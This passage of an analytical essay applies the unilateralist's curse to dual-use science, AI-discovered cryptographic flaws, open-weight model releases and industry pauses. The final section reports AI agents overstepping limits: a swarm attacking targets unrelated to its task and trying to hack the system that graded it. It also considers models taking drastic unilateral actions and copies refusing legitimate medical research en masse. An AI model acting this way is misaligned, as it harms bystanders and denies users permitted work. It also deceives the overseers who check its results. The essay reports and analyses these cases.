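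Some of the change came from better evidence, as the revised manuscript made it clearer that Fouchier's virus hadn't killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The options had also changed, because officials had found no workable way to send the missing details only to the researchers and health agencies that needed them. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the organisers had designed the March meeting to produce the result it did. The votes are therefore hard to treat as repeated, independent answers to the same question.

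The Dutch government had more power than the board, because it insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad. He applied under protest and got one. If the government had refused, it would have blocked the paper, but Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in Malta.

*PLOS ONE* published the horsepox paper in January 2018 after *Science* and *Nature Communications* had both turned it down. David Evans's team in Alberta, with money from an American drug company, had rebuilt the virus, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA as a possible vaccine. Critics thought the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox itself, but *PLOS ONE*'s committee for research that could be misused judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

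| Finding | Who could have stopped publication | Could another outlet undo a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1979 | The magazine, or a court for a time | Yes, a newspaper in effect did |
| Mousepox, 2001 | The authors, their institutes or the journal | Yes, if only the journal refused |
| Poliovirus, 2002 | The authors or the journal | Yes, if only the journal refused |
| H5N1, 2012 | The authors, the journals or, for one paper, the Dutch government | Yes, unless the Dutch government refused a licence |
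| Horsepox, 2018 | The authors, perhaps their funder | Yes, a third journal did |

### Can editors stop a dangerous paper?

A journal can refuse to publish a dangerous paper, but it can't stop another journal from publishing it. Suppose each editor independently recognises and rejects a harmful paper 84 per cent of the time. An author who tries up to three journals would then have a 41 per cent chance of getting it published, and one who tries up to six would have a 65 per cent chance. Editors could make better decisions if they treated earlier refusals as evidence of harm, but they seldom know about them. Journals could share a list of dangerous manuscripts, but the list would itself be dangerous.

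Breit's committee avoided this problem in 1940 because one editor's office handled most of the papers, but authors can now post a paper online before any journal sees it. In *Biosecurity in an Age of Open Science* (2022), James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink warn that such preprints could weaken controls at publication and recommend looking for risks earlier in the research.

The most important fact may also be public before a journal receives the manuscript. Evans's team told a World Health Organization committee about its horsepox work in 2016, and the press reported it in 2017. Refusing the paper could still have hidden the details, but not the fact that the method worked.

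### Review before the work begins

Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) that existing safeguards in biology suit dangerous materials better than dangerous information. They recommend anticipating hazards before the work begins. Research is easier to stop at the proposal stage, when nobody has a finding to leak or a career that depends on publishing it. Smith and Sandbrink suggest reviewing hazards at *preregistration*, when scientists record their plans before an experiment.

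Review is difficult because reviewers have to guess what an experiment will find. The mousepox team wanted to control a pest, and a reviewer who looked only at that aim might have approved the work. The danger of the H5N1 experiments would have been much easier to recognize, because the teams set out to learn whether the virus could spread between mammals.

Funders are well placed to insist on such a review. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused its funding for some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and then began reviewing such experiments before funding them. An executive order in May 2025 again halted federal money for work it classed as dangerous and called for a new policy. But a government can withhold only its own money, so a privately funded Canadian laboratory, like the one that made horsepox, could have carried on. The most optimistic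 funder can therefore still decide whether the work goes ahead.

### Telling the defenders first

Lewis, Millett and colleagues also recommend asking how much a finding would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that most favours the good ones. In *staged disclosure*, the discoverer first tells those who can build a defence, and tells others later or never. This can turn a harmful step into a useful one. Suppose full publication would do 3 units of good through defenders and 4 of harm through attackers, for a net value of −1. If a few trusted defenders could achieve 2 of the 3 units of good, with a one in ten chance of leaking everything, telling only them has an expected value of +1.7.

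Sharing the details of a dangerous finding only with people who need them works best when a few people can fix the problem quickly. A software company can often repair a flaw and send users the fix within weeks, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. Selective sharing also requires a system for distributing the details, and in the H5N1 case the board's first recommendation depended on one that nobody had built.

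Withholding details can also leave defenders worse informed. In 2013 Californian researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, and kept its genetic sequence secret because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked against it. Other laboratories might have found this sooner with the sequence.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

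In 2026 AI companies had to make such decisions about encryption, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. This first decision, to publish openly, was easy because neither attack affected any system in use.

Anthropic treated a later set of results more cautiously. They concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several systems meant to withstand future quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a new body of 21 cryptographers that advises on how to disclose a break in a cryptographic system. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November. The results came out on 30 November, together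 with the group's verdict that, against the current American standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach.

The most sensitive findings are still secret. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries. They are adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

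The weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The NSA and two other US agencies had reached a similar conclusion three days earlier. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

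Two laboratories could each have published their work on breaking encryption without the other's agreement, but neither did. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the work stayed secret for months after private talks began in the summer. Google had also told the government about its progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

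Restraint was easier here than in most of the virus cases because the companies could share their findings with an agency that already handled secrets, and because the post-quantum standards, which don't have the same weaknesses, offered a defence. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

Attackers still learn from the announcement that weaknesses exist, that they lie in the mathematics and that the newer standards don't have them. That risk seems acceptable because the warning makes others replace vulnerable systems sooner, but it makes the announcement a partial disclosure, somewhere between complete secrecy and full publication.

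### The case for openness

The strongest reason to publish is that someone else may find the same thing and keep it secret. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance each year of discovering a weakness. If defenders take five years to replace the affected systems, the attacker has a 67 per cent chance of finding it before they finish, compared with 20 per cent if they take one year. Secrecy can therefore do more harm than publication if it leaves defenders in no hurry.

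If a secret attack would do twice as much harm as open publication, the "someone else will do it anyway" test favours publishing when the attacker has more than a 50% chance of finding the weakness. Telling defenders privately may still be better than publishing or staying silent. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others will too. However, both had very capable models and were testing them for the same purpose, and a laboratory with weaker models might take much longer.

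Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, accepts the need for caution about disclosure but not for slower research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making them. Modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a stake in the subject, though the argument doesn't depend on it.)

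Her argument is convincing if adversaries would find the weaknesses by themselves, but weaker if they would have to steal them. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal them. Adversaries can't steal discoveries that haven't been made, so how far to slow such research depends partly on how well the companies can protect their results. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users can do.

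The timing is also an argument for openness. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out in July that the world is in the middle of replacing its older encryption. If AI can find flaws in the candidate replacements, it is better to know before everyone has adopted them.

The secrecy is already hurting defenders. Paoletto writes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify exactly what the discoveries are or which systems they affect. An organisation that can't replace everything at once has to guess what to replace first, and outside cryptographers can't check the claims or look for a cheaper repair. CIRG asks the companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each. Reports of failed attacks would be especially useful because they help defenders choose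 a system without showing anyone how to break one.

### A confidential panel

The leak table suggests that a few discreet people should make the decision, after each has judged the finding separately. The biosecurity board and CIRG both work roughly this way, but each has shown a different weakness.

The board could poll experts on a secret manuscript, but its members all worked from the same papers and briefings, so even a unanimous vote may have reflected a shared mistake. If members had written down their estimates before the discussion, it would have helped show how far they agreed. A panel also needs people who understand the defences as well as the danger, since the board's first answer failed because of a practical problem with sharing.

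People noticed CIRG and took its existence as evidence of catastrophe. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that *Nature* published a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and that a cryptic social media post then pointed readers to the group's new website, which promised a statement. A permanent panel that met every month, whether or not it had anything to discuss, would reveal much less.

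The panel may also have its own reasons to keep a finding secret. The NSA has the expertise to judge a cryptographic weakness and can keep a secret, but it also breaks codes, so it may gain from a flaw that others haven't repaired. In this case it issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, which is some evidence against that concern. Still, a panel that included independent cryptographers with access to the findings would be easier to trust.

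A panel like CIRG can advise only researchers who consult it, and those most confident that a finding is harmless have the least reason to do so. Funders and universities could correct this by requiring researchers to submit any result that meets written criteria for danger, even if they think it is harmless.

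## Does the argument apply to releasing AI models?

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its weights. Publishing the weights is much like publishing a dangerous finding, because anyone can download and copy them. A laboratory can instead keep the weights private and let customers use the model through a service, or use the model only inside the company. The unilateralist's curse applies differently to each of these options.

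| Step | Can the laboratory reverse it? | What can outsiders do about a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | No | Build defences afterwards |
| Offering the model as a service | Yes, but not the harm already done | Report misuse, so that the laboratory can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Training or using it internally | Yes, unless the model gets out or someone steals it | Very little, because they may not know about it |

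Publishing a model's weights fits the argument best, since one laboratory can do it alone and nobody can undo it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can stop distributing a model, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. A laboratory that waits can still publish later. Offering a model as a service fits less well because the laboratory can monitor how people use it and correct a mistake.

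### GPT-2 and its replications

The first big dispute over withholding a language model began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full version, which had about 1.5 billion. It then released larger versions in stages. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this left time between releases to study the risks and benefits.

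AI researchers were used to sharing their models. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly negatively. Some said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity.

OpenAI could delay releasing GPT-2 but couldn't stop anyone else from building a similar model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, trained a replication and announced that he would release it. He explained his reasons publicly first, which gave people who disagreed a chance to reply, and then decided not to release it. Like Fermi and Bohr in 1939, he complied without changing his opinion. He still didn't think GPT-2 was dangerous, but as he explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he expected someone to build a dangerous model one day and wanted the field to have safety norms by then.

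In August 2019 two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replication of the full GPT-2 model. *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. OpenAI and Leahy had both held back, but this one release was enough to make a full-size model public. It didn't change much, because OpenAI had already published a version half the size and planned to release the full model within months, which it did that November.

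GPT-2 doesn't seem to have caused the harm that OpenAI feared. When OpenAI released the full model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. By 2024, anyone could train a similar model for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). In an essay that Willison describes, Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI in 2019, wrote that it is easier to foresee a risk than to say when it will arrive.

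The most optimistic actors therefore seem to have been right about this model, but the episode is weak evidence about whose judgement was better in general. Suppose OpenAI put the chance of serious misuse at 20 per cent and its critics put it at 2 per cent. If no misuse follows, the odds favouring the critics' estimate over OpenAI's rise by a factor of only about 1.2, so one safe release can't settle a disagreement about small risks. Even a hundred releases of weak models might reveal little about the risks of a much stronger one.

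OpenAI also hoped to set a precedent. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence used a staged release for its own language model, Grover, although its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, doubted that GPT-2 deserved "all the fanfare". In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on the episode, Shevlane observes that staged release depends on coordination. A laboratory can choose its own schedule, but the delay is effective only until somebody else releases a similar model.

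### The marginal-risk argument

People who favour open release often argue that critics compare it with the wrong alternative. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine or another model, publishing one more model adds little danger. Kapoor and colleagues call the added danger the *marginal risk*, and set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
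2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The answer depends on the threat. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. But it found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts make them and users can easily remove the safeguards. It also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were missing at least part of the analysis. Those six hadn't shown an increase in risk, though they could still be right.

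Openly releasing AI models has benefits that the world loses if every laboratory holds back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists several: outside researchers can check a developer's claims, defenders can run the model on their own machines, and countries without a leading laboratory can adapt it to their languages. Considering these benefits is a useful corrective to the unilateralist's curse, which can make any release look reckless.

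But small additions can accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog in slowly heating water, and recommends first setting a tolerable level of total risk. Suppose each new open model adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious attack, and every laboratory accepts additions of up to one point. Twenty releases would each pass this test but together add ten points.

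The comparison can also strengthen the curse. If one over-optimistic laboratory publishes a dangerous model, that model becomes the baseline, and the next laboratory can correctly say that a similar one would add little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found versions of this reasoning in companies' safety policies. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, and Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. The companies' reasoning is understandable, because a fixed standard would penalise a careful laboratory without stopping a careless one.

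Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't weigh the benefits against the risks, cover dangers that nobody has thought of, or coordinate developers. The last two gaps matter most for the curse.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

By 2026 the marginal-risk argument was guiding decisions about much more capable models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service and said it would publish the weights eleven days later. In between, two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts,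 and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

Kimi K3, then, added little relative to the best closed models but more relative to other open models, the strongest of which had reached only step 11 on average. The answer can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. The comparison with open models matters more for a criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards.

In October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. This time it tried to limit the risk. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model wouldn't exceed what freely available models could already do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the scores were:

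| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but it still solved more than twice as many as its predecessor. Presumably much of the skill comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. By Moonshot's own measure, the release stayed within the limit the company had set, but only because DeepSeek's model had already raised that limit. If Kimi K3 had still been the strongest open model, the same release would have been a very large step.

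Moonshot's restraint still has some value. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced these skills frank and unusual for a product launch. A laboratory that cared only about its scores would not have done this, and others can now copy the method.

### How many laboratories, and how independent?

Only a few laboratories can build the most capable models, but this may not limit the problem for long because others catch up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that an open model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Leading Chinese open models did about as well.

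The number of actors that matters for an open release is therefore the number that can reach a given level of capability before the world has defences against it. Using the earlier figures, if publishing is worth −1, the chance that at least one of twenty laboratories publishes is 97 per cent if their errors are independent and 65 per cent if their errors have a correlation of one half.

The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because laboratories use many of the same tests. The institutes that examined Kimi K3 based its overall hacking score on a single public benchmark with 41 tasks. If a benchmark like this fails to detect a danger, every laboratory that relies on it will miss the danger too. Shared tests make it less likely that only one laboratory will wrongly favour publication but much more likely that all of them will, so agreement between laboratories is less reassuring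 than it looks. With five laboratories, the chance that all five make this mistake is 0.01 per cent if their errors are independent and about 1.5 per cent if the correlation is one half.

Errors can also spread after release. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open models, a flaw in one model can make them all fail together. A company that runs a closed model can fix it for everybody, but an open model's developer must rely on users to install the new version. Kapoor and colleagues also see an advantage, because people can customise open models, which may make the products less alike.

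The comparison is weakest in assuming that actors want the common good. Few AI companies would pass the earlier test of a scientist's motives, which was whether the scientist would have been just as happy for someone else to take the step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a firm that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, and that countries face a similar trade-off.

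An experiment with a simulated AI race suggests that competition can lead people to take risks even when they haven't misjudged the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe development offered a chance to catch up. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Better estimates of the danger wouldn't fully prevent such choices. In a real company, competition and misjudgement are hard to separate because a commercial interest in releasing a model also makes it easier to believe that the model is safe.

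### Models that stay inside the laboratory

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Mills reported that in late 2026 many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve such models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

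Keeping a model internal is in some ways also a unilateral step. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A laboratory can also use an internal model to build a stronger one, and outsiders who don't know about that decision can't object to it. If someone steals the weights, the laboratory can in effect no longer choose to keep them private.

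The curse explains this dispute only in part. A company's leaders can overrule its employees, so the most optimistic person there doesn't automatically decide. Among companies, the most optimistic one may decide, because any of them can train the next model. The employees' pessimism is significant evidence, since they have seen the models and many would gain financially from a release. But colleagues influence each other, so the estimates of two dozen worried employees aren't fully independent.

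### A pause that one laboratory can end

If several companies are afraid of going too fast, they could all agree to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive endorsed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. Within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace.

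Any one laboratory can end an agreement to pause. Suppose four laboratories pause, and resuming would be worth −1. If each follows its own estimate, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one resumes straight away. If they reconsider every three months, with new independent estimates, there is a 94 per cent chance that the pause fails within a year. Once one laboratory resumes, the others may decide that they would rather build a dangerous model themselves than let a less careful rival do it, even if they all preferred the pause.

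They may also have trouble telling whether anyone has resumed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race under a shared risk of disaster. High risk rules out perpetual racing, but a slower pace is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their progress. This is one reason Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.

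So far the commitments are mostly voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

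In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, though Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Under the proposal, the government could block training or releases, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

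Anthropic has taken smaller steps alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment, and will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that waited 60 to 90 days by itself could lose most of its lead, which may be why Anthropic chose a much shorter wait.

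If a government could block training, a risky step would need its approval as well as a laboratory's. In the example with four laboratories, suppose that the government makes its own estimate, which is as accurate as theirs and independent of them. The chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead falls from 50 to 8 per cent, while the chance of missing a step worth +1 rises from almost nothing to 16 per cent. If all the errors have a correlation of one half, perhaps because the government relies on the laboratories' own tests, the chance of the harmful step falls only from 37 to 12 per cent. The power to block training is therefore more effective when the government has independent test results.

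A national law also does not cover laboratories in other countries. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety, and welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had turned down wider cooperation. If the countries don't coordinate, the one with the most favourable view of a risk can still go ahead.

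Critics doubt the companies' motives. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a "chilly reception" for the plan outside Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, wrote that three leading laboratories had pleaded for strict limits on the same day. In response, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the laboratories might just want to block new competitors.

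The criticism is reasonable, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones can. It is also hard to test, because a rule that leaves fewer laboratories able to build dangerous models would both weaken the curse and protect the established companies. A company gives better evidence of sincerity when it accepts a burden that it doesn't impose on its rivals, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, although the delay also protected a valuable asset. Even a company that wants less competition can be right about the danger. Congress could reduce the worry by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models and by leaving the testing to people whom the companies don't pay.

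### AI systems that act on their own judgement

AI systems increasingly take actions themselves, so a model might also decide that a drastic step would be for the best, such as deleting dangerous data or reporting its user to the police. Many copies of the model could face similar choices, and because they share the same weights, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that a thousand copies of an AI model each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly taking a harmful step. If their errors are independent, about ten copies will take it, and it is practically certain that at least one will. If they all share one error, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them takes it and a 1 per cent chance that all thousand do. The expected number of mistakes is ten in both cases. The errors of real copies are probably partly correlated, since the copies share their weights but see different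 situations. A copy that consults the others learns little, because their agreement may only repeat its own error.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give priority for now to not undermining appropriate human oversight, since training may have left the model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. If Claude has doubts about a task, it should generally raise them or decline to continue, rather than take more drastic action on its own. Anthropic's reasons include that Claude often has little context, can't always check what people tell it, may be the target of deception, and shares its errors with its other copies.

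This is close to the principle of conformity, except that the model should defer to people instead of to other copies of itself. That seems right, because people are more likely to have different information and make different mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the problem with agents deferring to each other. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Their loyalty to the group made them more dangerous, though the case isn't an example of the curse, because they weren't well-meaning optimists.

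Declining is also risky when so many copies of a model do it together. If a model wrongly classifies a kind of medical research as dangerous, every copy may refuse to help with it, which is the reverse of the curse on a very large scale. People have a chance to find and correct the mistake if copies give users their reasons for declining and let the AI laboratory see how often this happens.
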